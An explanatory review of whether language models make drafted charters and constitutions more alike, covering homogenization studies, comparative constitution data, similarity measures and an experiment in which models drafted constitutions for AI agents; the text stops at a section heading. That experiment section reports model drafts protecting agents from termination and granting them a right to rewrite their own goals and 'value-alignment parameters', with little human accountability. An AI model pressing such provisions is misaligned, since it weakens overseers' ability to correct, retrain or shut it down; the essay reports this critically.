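# Do Language Models Homogenize Institutional Design When They Draft Governing Rules?

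## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write letters, essays and computer code, and can also use them to draft governing rules. Governing rules are texts, such as constitutions, charters, bylaws and statutes, that set out who decides, how, and within what limits. If many drafters use the same few models, their rules may come out more alike than rules that people write unaided. This is usually called homogenization, meaning a fall in the variety of outputs across drafters compared with a stated baseline.

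Suppose a new town needs a charter, the founding document of a body other than a state. A city charter covers how residents elect the council, how the council makes laws and how the city manages its money. The National Civic League's *Model City Charter*, a template from a US nonprofit, likens such a charter to a constitution. Five residents each ask a language model for a charter and give it only the town's name. Two use the same model, and the other three each use a different one. No two drafts share a full sentence, but all five open with a preamble about dignity and shared purpose, give power to an elected council of seven that hires a professional manager, and require a two-thirds vote to amend the charter.

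Five American lawyers might also have written matching drafts. Since its second edition, in 1915, the *Model City Charter* has recommended this same arrangement, in which an elected council holds all the city's powers and appoints a manager whom it can remove. Hundreds of cities use the template. Judging the five drafts therefore requires a human baseline, a set of human-written charters to compare them with.

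### Three things called homogenization

Researchers use "homogenization" to mean three different things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. Within-model similarity is similarity among one model's outputs, as when a resident asks a model for a charter ten times and gets ten near-copies. Between-model similarity is similarity among drafts from different models. The third meaning is that people who work with models may come to write alike, including in text that they edit or compose themselves.

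Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both kinds of similarity between model outputs. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Between models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82. Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, though, because pairs in the original study passed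 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

Within-model and between-model similarity can also move in opposite directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of content and form. A newer model's answers were more like one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released from 2023 to 2026 and found that answers from different providers became more similar. The apparent conflict is mostly due to how the studies measured similarity. Patel and colleagues relied on embedding distance, a single score for how far apart two texts are in meaning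 and style, and Qiu and colleagues also found convergence on that score.

The broadest claim is about people. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue in a review that shared models pull their users' language, perspectives and reasoning toward dominant patterns. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization more narrowly as "reduced diversity across users' outputs", which may appear in claims, themes, examples or phrasing.

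The evidence here is mixed. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, using the expert feedback the students had received. The models' revisions shifted the essays' meaning a lot and in a common direction, while the students' own revisions had shifted it a little and in various directions. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no homogenization among students who wrote with AI access, even though their essays contained a good deal of AI text and scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for quality. The results may differ because the models in the revision study rewrote whole essays, while the students in the experiment chose what to keep. The five residents could also choose what to keep before their council adopted anything.

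In all three uses, homogenization is a property of a collection of texts. *The convergence paradox* makes this point against writers who draw conclusions about individual minds from statistics about collections, and cites a study in which individual texts became more creative while the set became less varied. Similarly, a charter can serve its town well even as charters across the region converge, and reading that one charter closely will not reveal the convergence.

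### Wording, topics and institutional choices

Drafts can agree in their wording and layout, in the topics they cover, or in the institutions they set up. An institutional feature is one codable design choice in a set of rules, such as a second chamber, judicial review or an amendment threshold. These features settle who holds power and how the rules can change, and they can match when nothing on the surface does. Here are two invented clauses for a town with a council of six:

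- "The Council may amend this Charter by a vote of two thirds of its members."
- "No change to these founding rules takes effect unless at least four councillors support it."

The sentences have almost no words in common, and they create the same rule. Now the reverse:

- "The Mayor shall appoint the Town Manager with the advice of the Council."
- "The Mayor shall appoint the Town Manager with the consent of the Council."

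The two appointment clauses differ by one word. Under the version with "advice", the mayor can listen to the council and then appoint anyone. Under the version with "consent", the council has a veto. A comparison by shared words would rate the appointment clauses as near-duplicates and the amendment clauses as unrelated, even though the appointment clauses distribute power differently and the amendment clauses distribute it in much the same way. A comparison by topic would match both pairs, since each pair deals with a single subject, and so would miss the veto.

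Studies outside constitutional drafting confirm that texts can be similar at one of these levels and less similar at another. Qiu and colleagues compared answers across 18 current models and found them close in overall meaning, with much less overlap in wording. When people rated the overall similarity of pairs of answers, meaning influenced their ratings most, though form (lists, headings, length) had its own effect.

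Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a different split in computer code. He analyzed 61,565 submissions to 285 Kaggle programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. After AI assistants arrived, the text of the submissions grew more alike, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. The similarity was concentrated in routine matters such as variable names and data loading. By May 2026, about 92 percent of the submissions that set an arbitrary starting number for their random draws used 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel.

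Burtch's explanation is that contestants specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, and that those remaining choices converge on common defaults. He did not study governing rules, so applying his explanation to them is an inference, though a natural one. A resident who asks only for "a charter" leaves nearly everything to the model, including the size of the council and the vote needed for an amendment. A model's default design is the set of institutional features it proposes under those conditions. A resident who insists on a directly elected mayor makes at least that choice without the model.

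Direct evidence on rule-writing is easiest to collect at the level of topics, because a researcher can sort clauses by subject and count them. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, did this with 40 constitutions that models drafted for an imaginary community of AI agents. About six themes appeared in all or most of the drafts, but each model family had its own emphasis. Half of one family's clauses concerned cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with only 12 percent of another's. Such counts show which subjects the drafts share, but not whether two drafts that cover due process set up the same kind of court.

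### How a model produces a draft

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. To predict how a charter continues, it has to learn something about what charters usually contain. Sourati and colleagues note that the training text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, and that next-word prediction favors likely continuations over rare ones. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers. Next, they use preference tuning, which rewards outputs that people or other models rate highly. This makes the model more helpful but may also narrow the range of what it writes.

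The finished model writes a charter one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a random draw picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Suppose the draft so far ends with "The Council shall consist of", and the model gives "seven" a probability of 50 percent, "five" 30 percent, "nine" 15 percent and "eleven" 5 percent. (Real models spread some probability over many thousands of tokens.) Two residents with the same model and the same request can get councils of different sizes by chance.

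Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these odds before the draw. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds as they are. At 0.5, the chance of "seven" rises from 50 to about 68 percent. At 2, it falls to about 38 percent, and the chance of "eleven" rises from 5 to 12 percent. Close to zero, the model picks "seven" almost every time. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which discards the least likely options. With a cutoff of 0.9, "eleven" is discarded because the three likelier sizes already cover 95 percent.

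Raising the temperature is a weak way to get different institutions. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and if nearly all the probability lies on designs with a hired manager, a moderate increase will mostly vary the wording and keep the manager. Large increases tend to produce incoherent text, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Early draws also constrain later ones. Once the draft has a council of seven, a quorum of four becomes the obvious choice, so a single draw in effect settles both clauses.

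Many recent systems are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Such a system may work through the town's options before it drafts the charter. It produces those steps by the same repeated prediction, so a default can enter during planning as easily as during drafting.

### National constitutions and AI constitutions

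The word "constitution" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse in this field. A national constitution is the founding law of a state. According to Ricaud and Galushko, constitutional texts traditionally establish a social contract that sets out the powers of government and the rights and obligations of people in a community.

An AI constitution is a document that states how an AI model should behave and that developers use to train or steer the model. The best-known example is *Claude's Constitution*, from the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as a detailed account of the company's intentions for the values and behavior of its Claude models, with a crucial role in training. An AI constitution works mainly by affecting what a model learns, whereas a national constitution works through the courts, officials and citizens who act on it. When somebody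 asks Claude to draft a national constitution, the AI constitution used in its training may have some influence on the draft.

The documents in Ricaud and Galushko's experiment are called "constitutions" but fit neither definition. They set out rights and procedures for an imagined society of AI agents, and nobody trains a model on them, so they are closer to the town's charter.

### Why agreement is ambiguous

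When several models propose the same design for the town, there are at least three possible explanations. First, the design may be sound. The National Civic League holds that council-manager government has improved the performance of cities, and if that is right, a competent adviser would often recommend it. Second, the training data may be narrow, with a few templates and a few much-copied constitutions crowding out other designs. Third, the request may have included too little information about the town. A model that knows only the town's name cannot tailor a charter to a fishing village or a mining camp, so it uses a common design.

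Schaeffer and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a much simpler task. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The models' variety may have collapsed, or they may be faithfully reproducing human habits, since the river is among the oldest and most dominant human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that telling these explanations apart requires a matched set of human answers. They tried to collect one online but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

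Agreement is not always a fault. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by how much variety a user should want. Users should want no variety when a question has one correct answer, but they should want different strategies for a design problem with several partly checkable solutions, such as how to make a room both comfortable and cheap to heat. Drafting a charter is probably a design problem, although the parts that must comply with state law leave little room for invention.

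Human drafters also copy. Ricaud and Galushko cite the legal scholar Alan Watson, who argued in his work on "legal transplants" that law develops mainly by borrowing from other places and periods. The three explanations can also all be true of one charter. Its council-manager clause might be good advice, its preamble might imitate a few famous texts, and its council might have seven members only because nobody asked for a different number.

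## How varied human constitutions are, and how drafts are compared with them

Whether model drafts are unusually alike depends on how alike human-written rules are. National constitutions are the best-studied human baseline, because researchers have collected most of them and recorded what they contain. Their drafters have borrowed from a small number of templates for two centuries, and much of the remaining variety corresponds to when and where a constitution was written.

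### How researchers code a constitution

The largest collection belongs to the Comparative Constitutions Project, which the political scientist Zachary Elkins and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg started in 2005. *Laws of the Lands* (Reshanov, 2023) describes its method. Two graduate students read each constitution independently, one of them in the original language where possible, and answer a survey of 650 questions. Many are yes/no questions, such as whether the text provides at least one procedure for its own amendment. Elkins and Ginsburg then review both sets of answers and reconcile the differences. By 2023 the project had catalogued 799 constitutions and 2,999 amendments.

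This coding turns each constitution into a row of answers, which lets researchers compare hundreds at once but loses detail. For example, a "yes" to the question about voting restrictions shows that the text restricts voting, but not whether it excludes prisoners or people under 21. Depending on the question's wording, an answer may capture an institutional feature or only whether the text addresses a topic.

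On the surface, constitutions vary widely in length and content. The US Constitution has 7,762 words and India's has 146,385. Ecuador's lists 99 rights, and Brazil's has a section on sports. About 88 percent of current constitutions address voting restrictions, a quarter mention a census, and 20 percent regulate the mass media.

### A common core and separate families

Constitutions have the most in common in the rights they contain. In *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, Law and Versteeg (2011) coded all 729 constitutions in force in 188 countries between 1946 and 2006 on 60 yes/no items. Most of the items are rights, from freedom of religion to consumer protection. A few concern enforcement, such as judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws.

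The average constitution contained 19 of 56 substantive rights in 1946 and 33 in 2006. In 1946 no right appeared in more than 90 percent of constitutions. By 2006 nine rights did, and at least 97 percent of constitutions guaranteed freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality. The share of countries whose constitutions explicitly provide for judicial review rose from 25 to 82 percent.

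Constitutions as a whole grew slightly less alike between 1946 and 2006, although one would expect the opposite from these figures. Law and Versteeg compared every pair of constitutions in every year and found that average similarity fell from 0.377 to 0.352, on a scale where 1 means agreement on every item and −1 means disagreement on every item.

Their explanation is that constitutions have been dividing into two families. Libertarian constitutions concentrate on protecting people from the state, with bans on arbitrary arrest and detailed rights at trial. Statist ones give the state broad duties, such as providing education and work, and often give citizens duties too. The constitutions of Luxembourg and North Korea are both in the statist family, and both promise work, rest for workers and free vocational training. A constitution's position on the line between libertarian and statist,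 together with the number of rights it contains, accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the data. The share of constitutions near the middle of that line fell from more than 40 percent in 1946 to about 20 percent in 2006. Members of each family grew more alike while the families moved apart.

An average over all pairs hides this kind of structure. Law and Versteeg compare it to telling a tourist only the average distance between New York, Boston and Los Angeles, which would not reveal that New York and Boston are close together. The same problem would arise with model drafts if one company's models always proposed a strong president and another's always proposed a cabinet government. The average distance between drafts could be large even though the models proposed only two designs.

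In *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (2016), Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues compared the vocabulary of 194 current constitutions, in English translation, and used an algorithm to group similar ones. Three of the four groups broadly matched the former French, British and Spanish empires. The fourth included most of the former Soviet Union, along with Gulf and Scandinavian countries. The researchers could predict a country's group from its colonial history and type of legal system about 76 percent of the time.

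They then asked whether constitutions that share wording also share provisions. For each country, they ranked the other 193 by similarity of wording and again by similarity of provisions. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.227, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. New states often kept their former ruler's phrasing but changed the provisions. Real constitutions therefore often resemble the invented clauses about the mayor's "advice" and "consent", which have similar wording but provide for different things.

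Rutherford and colleagues also report that constitutions have grown more similar in their provisions over time, which seems to contradict the slight decline in similarity that Law and Versteeg found. But Rutherford and colleagues coded 234 provisions of all kinds, while Law and Versteeg coded 60 items on rights. The two teams may also have scored similarity differently, which matters, as the arithmetic below shows.

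Whether a constitution is presidential or parliamentary is a poor guide to what else it contains. *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Elkins and Ginsburg, 2013) found a fair amount of variety within each category. It concluded that where and when a constitution was written predicts the powers of the executive and legislature better than which of the two systems the drafters chose.

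### Legal transplants

Place and time matter so much largely because drafters read their neighbors' and predecessors' texts. Watson calls a rule that moves from one legal system to another in this way a legal transplant. In Reshanov's article, Elkins says, "People are plagiarizing constitutions constantly."

Some constitutions come close to copying another country's text. Versteeg and Zackin, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, cite historians who found that Argentina in 1853 and Brazil in 1891 took huge sections of their constitutions word for word from the US text, and that much of Japan's 1947 constitution closely paraphrases it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, recount that US General Douglas MacArthur gave members of his staff a week in February 1946 to draft a constitution for Japan, and that their draft became the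 core of the final text, which Japan had still not formally amended 62 years later.

The best figure for how much constitutions typically copy comes from US states. According to *Constitutional Innovation and Imitation in the American States*, a state took on average 20 percent of its constitutional language directly from another state's constitution. States borrowed more from nearby states, from constitutions written around the same time, and from states with similar party politics. Hudson observes in *Copied text in constitutions* that national drafters rely most on their own country's earlier texts but also draw on foreign ones.

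Constitutions also borrow ideas, which is harder to see than copied wording. Rockmore, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions*, looked for borrowed ideas in 591 national constitutions from 1789 to 2008. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and treated each group, or topic, as a legal idea. They then worked out which earlier constitutions could have supplied each text's topics, and built a network of descent reaching back to the US Constitution.

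In this network, constitutions are complex recombinations of earlier ones. Most influenced their successors only briefly, but a few did so for much longer. Dartmouth's *Big Data Creates Family Tree of Constitutions* (2017) reports that the growth of the family tree fits a Yule process, a model of births from evolutionary biology. However, shared topics alone don't show that one constitution descends from another. Two constitutions can share a topic because one drafter read the other's work, because both read a third text, or because both countries had the same problem to solve.

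*The Genesis of Constitutions* (Ramdas, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses computational text analysis to trace the influence of 16 "core" constitutions on 572 newer ones written between 1900 and 2020. The US Constitution of 1789, the Spanish one of 1812 and the French one of 1848 kept a significant influence throughout, and the French one of 1791 did so to a lesser extent. Austria's constitution of 1920 and France's of 1946 were the most influential of the twentieth-century ones. The influence of the old texts weakened from the early 1900s until the Second World War, then held roughly steady after the 1950s. Ramdas and colleagues read this as institutional inertia. The human constitutions that language models' drafts are compared with therefore already share a few strong, old sources.

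Their result also bears on an older argument about the influence of the US Constitution. Law and Versteeg (2012), in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, argued that from around 1987 other countries had become less and less likely to model their constitutions on the American one. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012), in *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, replied that similarity to the US text had been falling since about 1900, and in Latin America since the mid-nineteenth century. They also denied that the fall showed declining influence, arguing that later drafters had mostly added new rights to the old ones, and that constitutions had moved closer to the American text on the rights that were already common before 1850.

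Elkins and colleagues compare the mistake to scoring a typewriter on a checklist of a computer's functions. The typewriter would score badly, although the computer plainly descends from it. The choice of checklist matters in the same way for drafts written by language models. A draft that takes its whole structure from the US Constitution of 1789 and adds 30 modern rights will look distant from that constitution on a list of modern rights, and close to it on a list of eighteenth-century institutions.

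Law and Versteeg review four reasons drafters might copy other constitutions: to learn from successful countries, compete for investors, win acceptance abroad, or gain the benefits of having the same kind of system as their partners. Drafters also take shortcuts, such as imitating a constitution because it is well known or because others have already imitated it. Prestige is another reason to copy. *Don't Copy Argentina* recounts one scholar's view that the standing of the American model gave Argentina's constitution a "talismanic" authority.

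Copying is easiest to see in details that matter little. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Elkins and colleagues found the same minimum, the most common choice, in 30 percent of the 534 constitutions that set one for the head of state. For the lower house, 37 percent of 565 constitutions use the American minimum of 25. These numbers have stayed the same even though life expectancy has risen a great deal since 1789. As Elkins and colleagues point out, drafters have to adopt some rule, and copying one is easy. Burtch's programmers who left 42 in their code did much the same, so the spread of a default is not by itself evidence of a language model's influence.

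### Measures of distance

To say that one set of drafts is more uniform than another, a researcher needs a measure of the distance between two texts. For coded features, the most direct measure is the share of items on which the texts disagree. Two texts disagree on an item if only one includes it, and agree if both include it or both leave it out. Texts that disagree on two items out of five are therefore 0.40 apart.

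Law and Versteeg used a correlation called Pearson's phi instead. Let *a* be the number of items that both texts include and *d* the number that both leave out, while *b* and *c* count the items that only the first or only the second includes. Then

phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Phi discounts agreement that arises because both texts include a lot. Two drafts that each include four of five features but omit different ones, such as 11110 and 11101, agree on three items, a share of 0.60. But *a* is 3, *b* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0, so phi is −0.25. This discount may partly explain why Law and Versteeg saw average similarity fall while the common core of rights grew. Phi is also undefined for a draft that includes every item, because the formula then divides by zero. A model that tends to include everything on the checklist would produce such drafts.

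Rutherford and colleagues compared wording with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Embedding distance compares lists of numbers that a model produces from the two texts. The usual version subtracts the cosine of the angle between the lists from 1, so lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and so a distance of 0.4. The arithmetic is the same for real lists, which have hundreds of numbers or more. Researchers dispute whether embeddings track style or substance, so coded features are the safer choice for comparing institutions.

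For any distance measure, the dispersion of a set of *n* texts is the average distance across all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The dispersion ratio is the dispersion of the model drafts divided by that of the human texts. A ratio of 1 means the two sets are equally spread out, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model drafts are on average half as far apart as the human texts.

A low ratio might still be due to chance, especially with few texts. A permutation test checks this by pooling all the texts and randomly splitting them into two groups of the original sizes, ignoring whether a model or a human wrote each one. The researcher calculates the ratio for many such splits, or for all possible ones. The p-value is the proportion of splits with a ratio at least as low as the real one. A small p-value means that random splits rarely produce such a low ratio.

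### A worked ratio

In this invented example, a researcher codes each text for five features: a bill of rights, judicial review, term limits, a two-thirds vote for amendments, and an ombudsman who hears complaints against officials. Each text becomes a string of five digits, with 1 for a feature it has and 0 for one it lacks. Four model drafts are coded 11111, 11110, 11111 and 11101, and four human texts are coded 10010, 01101, 11000 and 00111.

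Four texts make six pairs. The model pairs differ on 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 1 of the five features, an average of 1.0. Dividing by five gives a dispersion of 0.20. The human pairs differ on 5, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 5 features, an average of 3.33 and a dispersion of 0.67. The dispersion ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.67, or 0.30, so it looks as if the models have removed 70 percent of the variety.

Suppose the first and third human texts, 10010 and 11000, date from the same period, while the other two come from different centuries. The two from the same period differ on two features, a distance of 0.40. If the researcher keeps only those two, the ratio rises to 0.50, even though the model drafts have not changed.

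| Human texts compared | Model dispersion | Human dispersion | Dispersion ratio | Splits with a ratio as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1 of 70 |
| The two from one period | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2 of 15 |

The last column gives the permutation test. There are 70 ways to assign eight texts to two groups of four, and only the real split has a ratio of 0.30 or less, so the p-value is 0.014. With two human texts there are 15 ways, and two of them have a ratio of 0.50 or less, so the p-value is 0.13. Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

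Yet the first comparison is the worse one. The test can show that the two sets differ by more than chance, but not why. Here, one reason is the difference in dates. The test also treats every text as an independent draw. Constitutions copied from one another are not independent, so a test on real ones will tend to overstate the strength of the evidence.

### The unmatched baseline

National constitutions differ in century, language and length, and each reflects a bargain among particular political forces. In an experiment, a model usually produces its drafts from a single prompt within a few days. Much of the difference in variety between the two sets would therefore exist even if the model drafted exactly as people do. A raw dispersion ratio includes all of that difference, so it overstates the model's effect.

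How uniform model drafts look can depend substantially on which year's constitutions they are compared with. When a share *p* of constitutions includes a feature, two constitutions picked at random differ on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In Law and Versteeg's data, 35 percent of constitutions protected women's rights in 1946 and 91 percent did in 2006. Two constitutions from 1946 would therefore differ on this feature about 46 percent of the time, and two from 2006 about 16 percent of the time. If every model draft protects women's rights, the drafts are much more uniform on this feature than the constitutions of 1946, but only somewhat more uniform than those of 2006.

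The same formula shows that the result can depend on which items are on the checklist. Nearly all constitutions now guarantee freedom of religion, so two of them differ on it about 6 percent of the time. Judicial review appears in 82 percent, so two constitutions differ on it about 30 percent of the time. Human constitutions vary little on near-universal rights, so models will seem to homogenize less on a checklist of those rights than on one of contested institutions.

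Drafts and human constitutions should first be matched by date. In several analyses, Elkins and colleagues found that the number of years between two constitutions was the most consistently strong predictor of how similar they are. For comparisons across eras, they suggest counting only the features that at least a quarter of constitutions had in each era. But a current model can draw on the fashions of the 2020s, so it is simpler to compare its drafts with constitutions from the most recent decade that has enough of them.

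The next thing to match is region, or rather the legal family that tends to go with it. Rutherford and colleagues' language groups show how much of the variety in wording comes from pooling former French, British and Spanish colonies. If the prompt asks for the constitution of a small Caribbean state, the fair comparison is with the constitutions of small Caribbean states. It also makes sense to match length, since a long text has room for more provisions.

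The best comparison gives people and models identical instructions and has each person work separately. Studies that ask people to design a government from scratch come closest to this. They remove differences of period, country and political circumstance all at once, although a volunteer who spends an hour on the task is very different from a constitutional assembly.

A researcher could widen the model set instead of narrowing the human set. For each constitution in the sample, the model would get a description of the country at that time, including its factions and its previous constitution, and write a draft. The model drafts would then be written for circumstances as varied as those behind the human texts. A low ratio in this comparison would be much stronger evidence of homogenization, at least if the model did not reproduce the adopted constitution from its training data.

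Human texts can also be matched too closely to the model drafts. Law and Versteeg note that many British colonies received ready-made bills of rights from London when they became independent. Because those texts largely came from one source, a researcher who compared model drafts only with them would find the human texts very similar to one another, perhaps more so than the model drafts. The right baseline therefore depends on what the drafters would have done without a model. If the town from the earlier example would otherwise have copied the *Model City Charter*, a language model that recommends the same charter removes little variety, but it could remove more if the town would have spent a year arguing over its own charter.

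### The reach of corpus evidence

Corpora of constitutions show how common each feature is, so a researcher who finds judicial review in every draft by a language model can see that most human drafters chose it too. If most of a model's drafts contained a feature found in only 5 percent of constitutions, imitation of the average constitution could not explain it. The corpora also show that borrowing and convergence among constitutions were well under way before language models could draft them.

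However, none of the corpus studies includes a model draft, and no published study has measured model drafts and national constitutions on the same scale. The worked ratio is therefore only an illustration, and the true ratio is unknown even for an unmatched comparison. The human evidence makes it likely that a fair comparison would give a higher ratio than a naive one, but it cannot show whether the fair ratio would still be below 1.

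Similar constitutional texts also do not guarantee similar government. Law and Versteeg found that countries with worse human rights records tend to have constitutions that contain more rights, even after allowing for wealth. *Lessons from Constitutional Culture and the History of Constitutional Transfer* argues that a constitution is most likely to succeed when its ideas are indigenous, and that the source of its adoption matters less. If so, two countries with nearly identical texts could fare very differently, and a dispersion ratio would not capture that difference.

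The corpora contain constitutions that countries adopted after committees, parties and sometimes voters had changed them, whereas a model produces a first draft. The closest human equivalent would be the proposals that delegates first brought to their conventions, including the ones that lost. Those proposals may have been more varied than the final texts, or more heavily copied.

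## Experiments in which models draft constitutions

Albert and Frazier, two advisers on constitution-making, point out that AI can now write a constitution for any country, and they argue that drafters should use it for some steps. No published study has compared the variety of such drafts with that of national constitutions, so the dispersion ratio is unknown. The closest studies measured other properties of the drafts.

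*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested 339 sets of rules for robots, which are AI constitutions rather than national ones. People wrote some of them, and language models generated others or amended the human ones. The paper gave each set to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and recorded how often the model then made the right yes-or-no judgment on a safety benchmark. Longer sets tended to score higher. The collection is promising material for studying homogenization, but the scores don't measure variety, because each constitution is scored separately and a hundred near-copies of a good one would all score well.

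In the most relevant experiment, by Ricaud and Galushko, models wrote 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. The experiment uses a single measurement, covering these drafts and 187 national constitutions, of how far each model-written clause lies from existing law. It does not measure how far the drafts lie from one another.

### Forty simulated assemblies

In each session, one language model played every member of a constitutional assembly. Five characters debated: an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Global Digital Rights Expert. A neutral Secretary kept the record and wrote the final text. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian opponent, the Sovereign Architect or "Hegemon". The sessions had five phases:

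1. Each debater writes three or four articles without seeing the others' work. The Secretary pools them and removes duplicates and names.
2. Each debater comments on the anonymous pool, and the Secretary maps where the comments agree and conflict.
3. Each debater reads the Secretary's summary and makes a final argument.
4. The Secretary drafts the constitution from the map and the final arguments, without going back to the original articles.
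5. Each debater votes for or against every numbered point, with reasons.

Ricaud and Galushko tested four conditions, with the Hegemon either present or absent and the agents' virtual world either closed or open to humans. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 twice in each condition. They ran Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed, once in each. All the sessions took place in April 2026, and none used the strongest models then available.

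The 40 drafts contain 627 clauses, or about 16 each. They are similar in size because the Secretary had instructions to fit everything into two to four articles of three to five points. The drafts therefore could not vary in length as national constitutions do.

To compare the clauses, Ricaud and Galushko sorted them into 11 themes and 50 subcategories. An AI assistant from a model family that took no part in the debates derived these categories from the clauses, and the researchers refined them. When two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 clauses, they chose the same theme for 64. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages for each theme are therefore approximate, especially for existential integrity, governance and transparency, which the coders found hard to tell apart.

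### What the drafts have in common

The shared core, which Ricaud and Galushko call a constitutional floor, covers about six of the 11 themes but only 11 of the 50 subcategories. They also describe it as eight provisions. Five are protection from arbitrary termination, protection of an agent's identity, a guaranteed minimum of computing power, special protection for vulnerable agents, and a ban on "digital slavery". The other three, which each appear in roughly 88 percent of sessions, are due process, a ban on irreversible environmental harm, and a ban on deceptive or deliberately opaque designs.

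All 40 drafts make the ban on digital slavery a red line, but only 12 of the 627 clauses carry that label. Each clause received a single label, and most clauses that mention the ban were given a different one. The clause counts alone therefore make one of the most widely shared provisions look rare.

The prompt partly explains the floor of protections that the drafts share. Every assembly had instructions to write a bill of rights and to cover negative rights, positive rights, protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines, so a draft's protections for vulnerable agents reflect those instructions. The unanimous ban on digital slavery is better evidence of a shared default, because the prompt required red lines but didn't suggest any.

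The set-up may also have made the drafts more alike through the Digital Rights Expert, a character that could consult the same four documents on digital rights in every session. The software ran the characters in alphabetical order of their file names, so the Expert went first each time. The Expert supplied 36 percent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with about 15 percent for each of the other regular debaters. Because this character took part in all 40 sessions, there is no way to tell how much of the baseline similarity would remain without it.

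The clauses on self-modification are the clearest case of drafts agreeing on a rule as well as a topic. Of the 49 clauses about an agent altering itself, 41 make it a right, four restrict it and none bans it. The right appears in three-quarters of the sessions and in every model family. Human legislators could reasonably have chosen a ban, a license or a waiting period. The prompt called for an "AI Bill of Rights," which favored a right, but it also called for red lines, which could have included a ban.

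Ricaud and Galushko suggest that self-modification is so unfamiliar that the models treat it as learning, the nearest human activity. But the rights the models grant go much further than learning. One GPT-OSS draft lets agents modify their "learning objectives, and value-alignment parameters", which amounts to letting them rewrite their own goals. No draft sets a threshold between adapting to experience and changing goals.

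### Where the model families differ

Outside the floor, the model families differ in emphasis. Z-AI gave half its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while GPT-OSS gave that theme only 12 percent. DeepSeek and Gemini each devoted 20 percent to red lines and harm, compared with around 8 percent for Mistral and Z-AI. Mistral's drafts had more on non-discrimination, control over data, and governance. Elephant and GPT-OSS spread their clauses more evenly.

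These emphases recurred across a family's sessions, so the drafts were similar within models but differed between them. National constitutions similarly fall into libertarian and statist families. A drafter who consults only one model would tend to get that model's emphasis every time and would have no way to notice it. However, the evidence for any one model family is limited to four or eight sessions.

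These are differences in emphasis. The experiment offers little evidence about differences in institutions, because the prompt covered rights, duties and red lines, but not a legislature, an executive or an amendment procedure. Governance clauses do appear, but the assemblies never had to choose between one chamber and two, or between a president and a cabinet. The 40 drafts contain almost nothing about most of the institutional features that researchers code in national constitutions.

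The models added little beyond what the prompt requested, as the clauses about humans show most clearly. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mention humans, and Gemini wrote 18 of those and Mistral nine. Such clauses appeared in only nine of 20 drafts when the prompt opened the virtual world to humans, and in four of 20 when the world was closed. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants human accountability in such a text has to ask for it in the instructions.

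### Distance from human law

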